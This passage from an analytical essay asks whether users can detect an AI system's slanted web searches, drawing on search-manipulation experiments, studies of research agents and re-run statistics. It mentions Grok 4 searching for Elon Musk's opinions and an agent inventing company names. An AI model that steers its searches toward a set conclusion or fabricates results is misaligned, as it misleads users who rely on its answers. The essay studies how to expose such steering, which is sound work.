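An app could also put the queries first, as the most useful part of the record. Reading the extracts from all 50 fasting results, about 5,000 words, would take about 20 minutes at an ordinary reading speed. Reading the five queries would take a few seconds, well within the time He and Liu's participants spent on sources, and would show whether the system had searched for risks at all.

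## Can people who read the record tell that a search was slanted?

Someone who opens a search record still has to recognise a slanted search without mistaking a fair one for slanted. As of late 2026, there seems to be no published experiment in which people judged whether an AI system's search was biased after seeing its queries and results. The evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on ordinary search engines, statistical models and AI agents.

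The closest experiment is in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024). Participants asked a conversational search system questions about a topic. Its answers supported their view, opposed it or were neutral. They then rated the system's bias on a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher numbers meant a lean towards their own view. The average rating was 3.28 for the supporting system, 3.05 for the neutral one and 2.64 for the opposing one.

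People noticed the slant only slightly. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a user of the agreeing system would give a higher rating than a user of the neutral one about 60% of the time, and a user of the opposing system would do so about 65% of the time. If nobody could tell the systems apart, both figures would be 50%. The participants were also rating a system they had just used rather than reading a record of its searches.

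### Slanted rankings that few people noticed

Most of the evidence concerns ordinary search results. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to a US Senate committee.

Epstein and Robertson randomly assigned participants to groups whose results on an imitation search engine favoured different candidates. Participants said which candidate they would vote for before and after using it to look the candidates up. In the first four experiments, Americans answered about a past Australian election, and a control group saw results that favoured no candidate. The participants in the fifth were undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election.

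| Experiment | Participants | Increase in support for the favoured candidate | Noticed the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US, undisguised | 102 | 48.4% | 25% |
| 2. US, lightly disguised | 102 | 63.3% | 15% |
| 3. US, more heavily disguised | 102 | 36.7% | 0% |
| 4. US, disguised as in experiment 3 | 2,100 | 37.1% | 8.6% |
| 5. India | 2,150 | 10.6% | 0.5% |

The increases are easy to misread because they are percentages of the people who already supported the favoured candidate. In the fourth experiment, that number rose from 701 to 961 out of 1,400 people in the slanted groups. This is a 37% increase, but the 260 additional supporters made up about 19% of those groups. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the 2015 results as shifting the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which makes the effect sound larger than it was.

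The Indian result was also well below 20%. It rose to 19.8% when Epstein and Robertson excluded 56 people who had reacted against the slant, but excluding people for that reason is bound to raise the figure.

To disguise the slant, Epstein and Robertson put a page favouring the other candidate in fourth place on the first page of results in the second experiment, and in third place in the third. No participant in the third experiment showed any awareness of the slant. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* also reports that a disguise in ranked lists of videos cut the share of people who noticed the slant from 33.0% to 14.6%, while votes still shifted.

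An AI answer might gain the same protection by accident. If the answer on fasting cited seven favourable pages and one unfavourable page, a reader could take the unfavourable page as a sign that the search was fair.

Noticing the slant didn't protect people either. In the fourth experiment, support for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed and by 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that people trust search rankings so much that a visible slant seems to confirm that the favoured candidate is better. The difference may be due to chance, since the margin of error for those who noticed runs from 32% to 58%.

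These experiments probably understate how often a suspicious reader would notice the slant. The researchers asked participants only whether anything about the results had bothered them, then looked for words such as "biased" in their comments. They didn't ask about bias directly because that might have led people to report bias they hadn't noticed. But this method would count someone who noticed the slant and didn't mind it as unaware. Also, users who open a search record because they doubt an answer are already looking for a problem.

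Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, report that a higher share of people noticed the slant. They ran similar experiments on artificial intelligence, fracking and the origins of sexual orientation, with 1,137 Americans who had no strong opinion on the topic. Support for the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%, respectively. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, which used no disguise, 38.2% of people in the slanted groups noticed the slant. Most did not, even though the list was sorted from one extreme to the other.

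### What a warning changed

A search record without commentary resembles the lists in those experiments because the slant is on the screen but nothing points it out. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) tested whether pointing out the slant would help.

Researchers asked 3,600 people, mostly Americans, to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband shortly before the 2015 UK election. Everyone could reach the same 30 pages, 15 for each candidate. In the slanted groups, all the pages for one candidate came first. A third of participants saw no warning, and another third saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result indicating the candidate that page favoured.

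| | No warning | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in support for the favoured candidate | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Noticed the slant | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |
| Increase among those who noticed | 67.9% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Increase among those who didn't | 36.8% | 23.6% | 13.3% |

The warnings removed between two-fifths and two-thirds of the effect, even though fewer than a quarter of the people who saw a banner about bias later mentioned bias. Either many participants noticed and didn't say so, or the warnings changed how they searched without making much of an impression.

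Epstein and colleagues conclude that noticing the slant made people more vulnerable to it without a warning and less vulnerable with one. The first claim has some support, although people who noticed may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their votes. The second claim is doubtful because those who noticed shifted less than the others with the banner alone but slightly more with the banner and marks, and both differences are within the margin of error.

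Participants who saw the marks spent more time on the 16th result, the first in the slanted lists to favour the other candidate, and clicked on it more often. A search record could use similar marks to lead a reader to the unfavourable pages on fasting.

A vague warning, such as "AI searches may be biased", would probably do less. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of searches about vaccination, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts.

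The warnings in the experiment were also always right, unlike those an app could give, because four people had scored every page in advance and the researchers had created the slant themselves.

Even the best warning left some of the effect. Only the neutral ranking, which alternated between the candidates, removed it completely. Alternating makes sense for two candidates in an election, but it could mislead on a medical question. If nine of the ten randomised trials of fasting were favourable, an answer that gave each side equal space would be slanted.

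### Does the order matter, or what people read?

The main challenge to these findings comes from a different research group, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues. In *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021), they point out that earlier experiments had filled the first page of results mostly with one side, so people might have changed their minds either because that side came first or because they had read little else.

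To separate the two explanations, they showed 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results, five for each side, on questions such as whether zoos should exist. Only the order of the results varied. In the most slanted version, the first five all took the same side.

About 70% of participants changed their opinion, but the amount of change didn't depend on the order of the pages. Participants rated the most slanted list as no less diverse than the most mixed one. They may have been right, since every list contained five pages for each side.

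The finding about opinions is less secure than it looks, because the main analysis measured how far people moved but not in which direction. It would miss a slanted order that turned a one-point shift against zoos into a one-point shift in favour. When Draws and colleagues later looked at direction, they found signs of an effect. On a seven-point scale, opinions moved 0.50 points towards support when five supportive pages came first, and 0.17 points towards opposition when five opposing pages came first. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

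Those participants had also read different pages. When supportive pages came first, 74% of the pages they clicked on were supportive, compared with 32% when opposing pages came first. Across the whole study, people tended to move towards the side they had read more about. The order could therefore matter mainly by changing what people read.

If that is right, a search record that lists 20 unfavourable pages on fasting will not help a reader much if they only skim the titles. Putting an answer above the results may reduce reading further. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports an experiment in which people opened an average of 4.25 results without an answer box and 3.35 with one.

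The record may also come too late to change a user's opinion. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang, 2024) found that, in sessions of three queries on debated topics, most attitude changes happened at the first query. Users of an AI system normally read the answer before they open any record, so they may already have formed an opinion by the time they see the searches.

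### Labels that show each page's viewpoint

In *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion* (2021), Rieger, Draws and colleagues hid some search results behind a warning label until the user clicked to reveal them. Among 328 participants, hiding results that agreed with a person's view reduced how often they opened such results. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the reduction came from the label and how much from the extra click.

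In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People* (2023), software labelled each search result as against, neutral or in favour, and some of the 203 participants also saw an explanation of the label. People who saw labels and explanations clicked on a wider range of viewpoints, but their opinions didn't change in any systematic way.

Neither study measured whether people thought the list as a whole was slanted. Both suggest that labels change what people choose to read, as the marks in the election experiment did. That effect is useful in a search record because most of the evidence of a slant is in pages not mentioned in the answer.

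Someone has to write the labels, and how hard that is depends on what they describe. Draws and colleagues asked paid online workers which side each page took, and the workers agreed well with each other, scoring 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But the researchers had picked pages that expressed an opinion. Judging whether a text is biased is harder. Epstein and colleagues cite a study in which trained people identified biased language with less than 60% accuracy. Labels like "reports no benefit" are therefore more realistic than labels like "biased source".

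### When more detail makes errors harder to see

Showing people how a system works can make them worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Participants who saw how the model calculated its prediction were less able to detect and correct its large errors than those who saw only the result. The researchers suspect information overload.

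A search record could cause the same problem. Someone working through 50 results may stop asking the simple question of whether the answer mentions any risks.

The comparison is limited, though, because the apartment model's calculation gave participants no new information about the apartment, while a search record can contain new evidence about fasting, including the trials that the answer left out. The record would be most like the calculation if it consisted mainly of technical steps, such as the times of searches and the program that filtered the results.

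Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI system's advice only if it lets them verify that the advice is correct. Describing the system's reasoning is not enough, and for many tasks no explanation makes verification easy.

A search record can't verify that fasting helps people with diabetes, because that requires judging the trials. But it can help the reader check whether the search was fair. Queries can be easier to check than result lists. Anyone can see that "benefits of fasting" is a loaded query, and Grok 4's users needed only its queries to spot that it was looking up Elon Musk's views. A list of 50 titles is harder to check, because the reader has to work out which pages are favourable and how good they are.

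Research on AI agents has had similar results. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which more detail about an agent's actions made its behaviour harder to understand. In one, developers struggled to diagnose faults from long raw logs, so the researchers built DiLLS, a tool that shows the overall plan first and the individual actions on request.

Wu and colleagues built a tool that turns the log of a finished task into a diagram of its steps, then asked 20 regular users of AI agents to review tasks that contained errors. Participants understood the work better and found more errors with the diagram than in a "prompt-only" condition without it. Some of these errors could not be found from the final output alone. Participants succeeded mainly when they compared several kinds of evidence rather than relying on one.

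This is encouraging, but only 20 people took part, and they were looking for mistakes in the prompt or in the agent's work. Most mistakes of this kind are in a single step, such as when an agent that screens job applications skips a file. In a slanted search, every step may look reasonable, and the reader can see the problem only by comparing many steps. A diagram of the 12 pages the system opened wouldn't show that it had cited only the favourable ones.

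### Why most suspicions could be wrong

Even a fairly perceptive reader would often be mistaken if slanted searches were rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system slants the search for 1 answer in 100, and a reader who studies the record catches 60% of the slanted searches but also suspects 10% of the fair ones.

Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are steered and the reader catches 60 of them. The other 9,900 are fair, but the reader suspects 990 of those. The share of suspicions that are correct is therefore

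60 / (60 + 990) ≈ 5.7%

Readers raise more than 16 false alarms for every steered answer they catch. Only 40 of the 8,950 answers that raise no suspicion are steered, or about 0.4%, so readers have better reason to trust those.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Suspicions that are correct |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7% |
| Reader catches 90% of steered answers, not 60% | 8.3% |
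| Reader suspects 5% of fair answers, not 10% | 10.8% |
| Reader suspects 1% of fair answers, not 10% | 37.7% |
| System steers 10 answers in 100, not 1 | 40.0% |

Better detection helps little, because even a reader who caught every steered answer would still have 990 false alarms. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The assumed 60% detection rate may also be too high. In experiments by Epstein and his colleagues, the highest share of people who noticed a slanted ranking was 38%. At that rate, fewer than 4% of suspicions would be correct.

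Nobody knows how often real systems steer their answers, and the rate probably varies by subject. Readers have more reason to suspect an answer about the company that built the system than one about the boiling point of water.

A low success rate also matters less when a false alarm does little harm. Someone who takes insulin might happily spend a few minutes on each of 17 false alarms to catch one answer that leaves out a dangerous side effect. The same rate would be unacceptable if users publicly reported each suspicion as proof of manipulation, or stopped using a system that was nearly always fair.

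### Designs that could reduce false alarms

Many false alarms would come from fair searches on questions where the evidence really favours one side. Showing readers which side the good evidence favours could reduce false alarms without making steered answers harder to spot.

One option is to show the results of a neutral search beside those the AI system used. If a plain search for "intermittent fasting type 2 diabetes" also returned mostly favourable pages, the reader would have less reason to suspect the answer. Suppose this comparison led the reader to drop 80% of the false alarms in the example, but also 10% of the correct suspicions about steered answers. Then 54 correct suspicions and 198 false ones would remain, so about 21% of the remaining suspicions would be correct.

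Readers might misinterpret the comparison. Han, Shah and Saelid (2021), in *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, showed people a real page of Bing results beside an altered page with more diverse results. Overall, people preferred the original because they found its results more consistent and relevant. They weren't asked which page was more biased, but their answers suggest that a list that repeats one conclusion may look more relevant than one that includes disagreement, so readers could think the slanted search is the better one.

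Another option is a short summary of the viewpoints that the system found and cited. For the original fasting example it might read:

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Pages found | 20 | 20 |
| Pages opened | 8 | 4 |
| Pages cited | 8 | 0 |

The table lets readers see the pattern without classifying 40 pages themselves. But it could produce many false alarms on its own, because it doesn't show how good the pages are. Adding a row that counts only the strongest evidence would help. Eight favourable citations would no longer look strange if that row showed nine favourable trials and one unfavourable one. If it showed five of each, the reader would have a much better reason for suspicion.

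The summary would also need accurate labels. If software put one page in ten on the wrong side, the chance that it would label all eight favourable citations correctly is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

So more than half the time, the summary would show at least one unfavourable citation when there were none. In the election experiments, fewer people noticed the slant when a single page favouring the other side appeared near the top. Each label should therefore link to the passage it is based on, so readers can check the one page that seems to balance the answer.

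## What is gained by letting users re-run or change a search?

A reader who suspects that a search was slanted can test this by searching again. A 1996 experiment, long before AI answers, compared people who could only see what a search engine was doing with people who could also change it.

### Seeing the search terms and editing them

Jürgen Koenemann and Nick Belkin studied relevance feedback, in which the user marks some results as relevant and the search engine adds words from those documents to the query. *Supporting Interactive Information Retrieval Through Relevance Feedback* (Koenemann, 1996) describes the experiment, in which 64 complete novices searched 75,000 Wall Street Journal articles for material on set topics. Each participant had two 20-minute tasks and did one on a basic version without feedback. For the other task, a control group again had no feedback, and the rest used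 one of three versions with feedback.

- The hidden version added words to the query without showing them.
- The visible version showed the added words.
- The editable version also let the user change the list of added words.

The textbook *Modern Information Retrieval* (Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, 1999) reports that the editable group needed an average of 5.8 rounds of searching, compared with 7.7 for the hidden group, 8.2 for the control group and 8.8 for the visible group. The editable group's top results also contained a significantly higher share of relevant articles than the control group's, with the hidden and visible groups in between.

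People who could edit the words finished in fewer rounds, while people who could only see them took slightly more rounds than people with no feedback. The evidence on relevance is weaker because the significant difference is between editing the words and no feedback, not between editing them and only seeing them.

Editing might help more because the user can remove an unwanted word directly. Suppose a user marks an article on fasting and diabetes as relevant, and the engine adds "glucose", "weight" and "Ramadan" to the query. With the hidden version, articles about religious fasting appear and the user doesn't know why. With the visible version, the user can see the cause but has to work around it, perhaps by marking different articles and hoping the engine picks better words. With the editable version, the user can delete "Ramadan" from the query.

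Users who can read a search record but not re-run the search can notice that a query is missing, but they can't see what that query would have returned.

The experiment measured relevance, though, and a relevant list can still be slanted. Someone who hopes that fasting works could delete "hypoglycaemia" (low blood sugar) from the added words and get ten highly relevant, favourable articles. Several participants said they preferred the "lazy" approach of picking from suggested words to thinking up their own, so users might be more likely to use a ready-made counter-query than an empty search box.

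### Stopping an agent during its research

Some recent systems let users change an AI's research while it is under way. *InterDeepResearch* (Pan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for deep research, in which an agent searches for many minutes and then writes a long report.

They first interviewed eight frequent users of deep research products and watched them work. Most commercial products showed some of the process, but the participants found the displays simplified and incomplete. One user of OpenAI's product could see that it was searching or reading, but said, "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading." Another sometimes noticed the agent going in the wrong direction and said, "I can only watch helplessly as it continues down that path." To correct the agent, users had to wait for the report and then start another long round of research.

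InterDeepResearch shows the research in three panels. One has the agent's running commentary explaining each step, another has a diagram of which steps depend on which, and the third has the search results, pages and notes. The user can press Stop at any time, quote something from the record and tell the agent what to do next.

Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a recruiter who wants a list of Chinese founders in one intake of Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups. She selects a founder's name, clicks Trace and finds that it came from the website Company Launch Tracker. She thinks the agent is picking up names haphazardly, so she stops it and tells it to find a complete list of companies first. Later she sees many pages failing to load, checks the company names against the list and discovers that the agent has invented them. She quotes the list and tells the agent to follow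 it in order.

A user could handle the fasting question the same way, by stopping the agent after its third query and asking it to search for the risks to people who take insulin. But the agent would still have its notes from the favourable pages it had already read. To save space, InterDeepResearch replaces the full text of pages with a pointer once the agent has written notes from them, so any slant in those notes could carry over into the rest of the research. In the later user study, one participant wanted to be able to delete earlier material and another wanted to edit it. Without such a feature, a user who wants an independent check would do better to start a new session.

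The user study had 15 participants, all frequent users of deep research products. Each completed a task from a list and then one of their own, and rated the system from 1 to 5. The average was 4.8 for showing the research process clearly, 4.4 for changing its direction and 4.5 for satisfaction with the results.

These scores are high, but there was no comparison group, and nobody tested whether participants could find a planted bias or whether their interventions made the reports more accurate. Pan and colleagues tested the system's accuracy on two standard question sets, but without user involvement. One participant said that after working with the agent, "I can be quite confident that the final research report contains truthful information." That confidence could be justified, or it could be the effect Buell and Norton found on travel websites, where people valued a search more because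 they had watched it.

### Approving the plan before the search

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a research tool from the Allen Institute for AI that lets users intervene earlier.

1. The user chooses some research papers, and the system infers a profile of the user's knowledge, working style and opinions. The user can edit or switch off each inference.
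2. The user asks a question, and the system proposes actions such as finding papers on a particular subject or adding a section on measurement. The user can edit these or switch them off too.
3. The system turns the question and the approved actions into several search terms, where the tool it was based on would have used only one.
4. The system writes a report and highlights the passages that relate to each action in a different colour.

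The user therefore affects the search before it returns any results. But the system still writes the proposals. If every proposed action for the fasting question were about the benefits of fasting, a user could approve them all, feel in control and still get a one-sided search.

Tailoring the proposals can also make them contradict the question. In tests with simulated users, an AI judge found this in 16% to 28% of personalised proposals, depending on the model that wrote them, and in about 6% to 11% of general ones. The judge also found that the finished reports followed only 83% of the requested actions, so a user who approves a search for risks may need to check the tool record to see whether it took place.

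Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 people who used the tool. The participants found 73% of its profiles, actions and reports satisfactory. They also identified nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. The interviews are better evidence than ratings alone because they show that users notice faults when they can compare the system's assumptions with what they know about themselves. But this study, like the one of InterDeepResearch, measured satisfaction and usefulness and did not test whether users could detect a slanted search.

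### A re-run test that a user could perform

"Re-running" can mean three things. Sending the same query to the search provider again checks the list of results. Asking the AI system the same question again checks the whole process, because the model may write different queries. An app that had saved the original results could also give them back to the model and ask for a new answer, which would check only how the model selects and summarises pages.

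Suppose the record for the fasting answer contains the loaded query "benefits of intermittent fasting for diabetes". A user could take these steps to find out how much the wording mattered.

1. Send the query again unchanged, to see how much the results vary anyway.
2. Send a neutral version, such as "effects of intermittent fasting on diabetes".
3. Send a counter-query, such as "intermittent fasting diabetes no benefit".
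4. Send the neutral version to a different search provider.
5. Compare the lists, read the best pages that the original search missed, and ask the AI system about them.

The last step works better in a new conversation. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that AI services tended to answer in the direction a question implied, so a model that has just read "no benefit" might change its answer to suit the user.

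A common way to compare two lists is the Jaccard index, which Sharma and Suchdev also used to compare their agents' runs. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of distinct items on either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score ranges from 0 for lists with no pages in common to 1 for identical lists. If two lists of ten pages share four pages, they contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 distinct pages, so the score is 4/16 = 0.25. This can look surprisingly low, since each list shares 40% of its pages with the other.

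The next table shows how the test might turn out. The numbers are invented.

| Search | Pages shared with the original list | Jaccard index | Favourable pages out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, loaded query | – | – | 9 |
| Same query again | 7 | 7/13 = 0.54 | 9 |
| Neutral wording | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 | 5 |
| Counter-query | 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 | 1 |
| Neutral wording, other provider | 2 | 2/18 = 0.11 | 5 |

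The last column is more informative than the index. Repeating the loaded query changed three pages, but the list still had nine favourable ones. The two neutral searches returned very different lists from the original, both evenly split. This suggests that the wording, rather than chance or the choice of provider, produced the favourable list.

The index alone couldn't have shown this. If the neutral search had replaced six favourable pages with six other favourable pages, the index would still have been 0.25, and the user would have had no reason to suspect the wording. The index also ignores the order of the results, although Xiao and colleagues found that order affects what a model reads.

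The results of a counter-query need careful reading because its wording is loaded too. A search for "no benefit" will find pages that report no benefit, whether or not they are right. It is still useful for finding the strongest unfavourable studies. The original answer looks more secure if the search finds nothing stronger than a few blog posts, but if it finds a large randomised trial that the answer left out, the user can ask about that trial.

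### How much results differ without any steering

Even fair searches can return very different pages. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Liu and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search, Google's AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash over two days in December 2025. All three returned sources for 7,439 of these queries, averaging about nine or ten sources each.

The table gives the average Jaccard index for each pair of systems. It also shows how similar the sources were when Grossman and colleagues ran a sample of 100 queries twice on the same system. The last column converts each index to the number of pages that two lists of ten would share.

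| Comparison | Jaccard index | Shared pages out of 10, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search, same query twice | 0.78 | 9 |
| AI Overviews, same query twice | 0.66 | 8 |
| Gemini, same query twice | 0.46 | 6 |
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 | 3 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 | 3 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 2 |

The two AI systems had the least in common, although AI Overviews run on a version of Gemini. It would be normal for eight of the ten pages to change when a user took the fasting question from one to the other, so a different list is not by itself evidence of steering.

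Ordinary search engines also differ from each other. Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing using rank-biased overlap, a measure that also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list. The two engines scored 0.14, which is less overlap than Google Search had with either of Google's AI systems (0.23 for AI Overviews and 0.21 for Gemini).

The comparison is limited because Google's AI systems probably show only the sources they used, while Google Search shows a full page of results. Some of the difference could come from which sources the AI systems cited rather than which ones they found.

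Several ordinary causes can change the sources.

A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can write different queries and choose different pages each time. Sharma and Suchdev collected all 36 of their company comparisons within about six minutes, which left little time for the web to change. The average source overlap between two reports was 44% for the OpenAI agent but only 5% for the Anthropic agent. The Anthropic agent cited about 35 sources per report, so two of its reports typically had three or four in common. Yet its conclusion stayed much the same when the prompt gave no priority, with all six reports balancing growth against resilience and none picking an overall winner.

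**Small changes in wording.** Grossman and colleagues made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's", shortening "United States" to "U.S." or adding a question mark. For AI Overviews, rank-biased overlap was 0.69 when they repeated a query unchanged and 0.49 when they edited it. For Google Search, it fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and for Gemini it barely changed. The answers tended to differ more when the sources did. A user who rewords a loaded query should also try a trivial edit, since part of the change may not come from removing the slant.

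**Device and location.** Moving a search from New Jersey to Texas made almost no difference, lowering the Jaccard index for AI Overviews from 0.66 to 0.64. Switching between a phone and a computer lowered it to 0.55. Differences between countries can be much greater. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran queries in 243 countries and found that in most countries that had the feature in 2025, Google showed AI answers for more than half of the queries. The share was 7.4% in Iceland, and France had no AI answers.

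Re-running a search can show how the search system has changed over time. Aral and colleagues sent the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Since the queries were identical, the change must have come from Google's policy or technology. A user who repeated a Covid search after a year might have seen a confident AI answer where there had been only links.

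A system may personalise results using what it knows about the user, as MyScholarQA does openly with its profiles. In ordinary Google searches, the effect may be small. One of Grossman's colleagues searched by hand while signed in to a Google account, and the results matched those of automated searches about as closely as the automated searches matched each other. But the test covered only one person's account and 100 queries.

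Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that both Google Search and AI Overviews used regularly, including Nature, Wiley and ScienceDirect. All of them block the program that collects pages for Gemini. These blocks apply to every question, so the lack of Nature papers in Gemini's answer about fasting doesn't show that evidence was left out selectively. The answer could still lean one way if the missing journals contained most of the unfavourable trials.

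Even large studies can disagree about how AI search differs from ordinary search. Aral and colleagues found that Google's AI answers linked to the 1,000 most popular websites more often than ordinary results did, while Grossman and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different queries, countries and dates, any of which could explain the disagreement. A user who compares a few result lists has much less evidence than either study.

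### How many repeats are enough?

Because results vary even when a search is repeated unchanged, it is useful to compare the change from rewording with the change from repeating. Sharma and Suchdev made this comparison for their agents' search words. The Anthropic agent's searches shared 41% of their words when the user's priority was the same and 33% when it was different. The OpenAI agent's searches showed no such gap.

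To check whether the eight-point gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels that recorded each run's priority and counted how often the shuffled data produced a gap at least as large. It rarely did, so they concluded that the Anthropic agent did search differently. It took 18 runs to establish this.

The same method shows how few repeats would be too few for a user. Suppose the user runs the loaded query n times and the neutral query n times. There are C(2n, n) ways to divide the lists into two equal groups. Even if the real division produces the largest gap of all, swapping the names of the two groups produces the same gap, so the smallest possible probability of getting it by chance is

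2 / C(2n, n)

With three runs of each query this is 2/20, or 10%. With four it is 2/70, or about 3%. The user would therefore need at least eight searches, four for each query, before the result could pass the usual 5% threshold, and more if the difference was small. Few people would run that many searches by hand, although software could.

Most users don't need this kind of proof. If a single counter-query brings up a large trial showing that fasting is dangerous with insulin, that trial matters however much the result lists vary. Repeating the test matters more to someone who wants to claim publicly that a system is slanted. In the Grok 4 case, several people repeated the test, which made chance an unlikely explanation, and rewording the question could change the result.

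Repeating a question won't reveal a slant that appears every time. If the model always searches for benefits, asking the same question ten times will produce ten favourable answers. Only changing the query or the provider can reveal the slant.

### Are the user's own queries fairer?

Letting users write their own searches gives them control, but they may use it to look for what they want to find. Aral and colleagues report an example from the University of Washington. When someone typed "beneficial effects of nicotine" into Google, the AI answer listed better mood, better concentration, reduced appetite and less muscle tension. The slant came from the user's query, and a person who hopes that fasting works could introduce a similar slant by replacing the AI system's neutral query with a favourable one.

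Neutral wording doesn't guarantee a neutral answer either. Grossman and colleagues included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. About a third of the AI Overviews for these questions began by agreeing or disagreeing, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers, though some went on to give both sides.

Users often have information that the system lacks. The recruiter in Pan and colleagues' example guessed from experience that a full list of companies existed. Someone with diabetes knows which drugs they take and can name them in a search about fasting. Users' searches may be better informed than the system's but no fairer.

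Re-running also lets users pick the answer they prefer. Suppose the evidence is close, and a fair system recommends fasting in 30% of its answers. A user who asks five times has a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

of getting at least one recommendation. If the user stops there and forgets the earlier answers, the ability to re-run has made the slant worse. An app could discourage this by keeping every run in the record and showing the totals, for example "1 of 5 answers recommended fasting".

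It could also offer queries in pairs, such as "intermittent fasting improves blood sugar trial" and "intermittent fasting low blood sugar trial", so that users can find evidence of benefit and harm with equal effort. Library tools such as Primo already let users open and edit the system's query, which makes it easy to add the second search.

### What a repeatable record needs

To repeat a search, a user needs more than the words of the query. The experiments above suggest what else the record should include.

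| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact query, including punctuation | adding a question mark can change the sources |
| Date and time | Google's treatment of the same query changed within a year |
| Search provider | Google and Bing return very different pages |
| Country and type of device | both can change the sources or remove the AI answer |
| Model version and settings | a newer model may search differently |
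| User profile and standing instructions | they can change what the system looks for |
| Blocked or allowed sites | a repeat without the same limits is a different search |
| Full result list, in order | without it the user has nothing to compare |

An app can easily provide some of these items, such as which model it requested and when it sent each query. It may be unable to provide others, since a search provider can change its ranking without telling anyone. Li and Zhao couldn't even be sure that the model name they requested always referred to the same version.

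Even with a complete record, a user may therefore be unable to repeat a search exactly. If a user runs the fasting query a month later and gets different pages, the provider may have changed its index, or the original list may have been unusual. A saved copy of the original results at least lets the user see which pages the model could choose from.

Researchers can share such copies. Sharma and Suchdev published their prompts, run records and collection code, so other people can check their comparisons without reproducing the same searches. An app could give users a similar file for a single answer, with the five fasting queries, the 50 results and the settings. A user could take the file to a doctor or librarian, who could examine the original search and run a better one.

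## Can someone else check the record on the user's behalf?

If most users don't read the search record, someone else could read it for them. A few attentive users might expose a slanted search to everyone, or an automated auditor, usually a second AI model, might check every record. Both have worked in some cases. But the published tests of automated auditors mostly cover answers already known to be wrong, or claims that contradict the record. A slanted answer may not have been identified as wrong, and its claims may all match the record.

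### Can a few attentive readers protect everyone?

Scholars of law and economics call a similar argument about standard contracts the informed-minority hypothesis. Most buyers never read the terms, but a seller in a competitive market can't easily tell who does. If enough buyers read and reject bad terms, the seller has to offer fair terms to everyone. Similarly, an AI company might avoid steering because it would lose the users who check.

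Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, looked for such a minority among software shoppers by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read a small part of it at most.

A small number of readers therefore puts little pressure on a seller. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company earns $50 per sale and that a harsh term is worth an extra 50 cents per customer. Among 1,000 buyers, the term brings in about $500. If two buyers read the term and leave, the company loses $100 but still gains about $400. About ten would have to leave before the term stopped being profitable.

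Bakos and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is reading and understanding the terms, since getting to them takes shoppers very little effort. If search records are similar, moving the record closer to the answer won't be enough to create an informed minority.

More users may read a search record than a licence, because the record concerns a question they have just asked. In NYU Law's interview *Focusing on the Fine Print*, Marotta-Wurgler limited the finding to the software market and called for separate studies of other markets.

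### When readers can publish what they find

The market argument depends on there being enough readers to cost the company money, but one reader may be enough to expose a problem publicly. PC Pitstop, a software company, once hid a clause in its licence offering a reward to people who read that far. According to *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, four months passed before a user noticed the clause and claimed $1,000.

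What matters for exposure is how many people face the same slant. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 studies the record and half of those spot the slant. Each user then has a 0.05% chance of catching it. If 10,000 people ask about the same subject and get the same slant, the probability that at least one catches it is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If only 100 people ask, it is about 5%.

Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions were easy to expose because many people could ask the same question, the queries were on the screen, and users could share links to their conversations.

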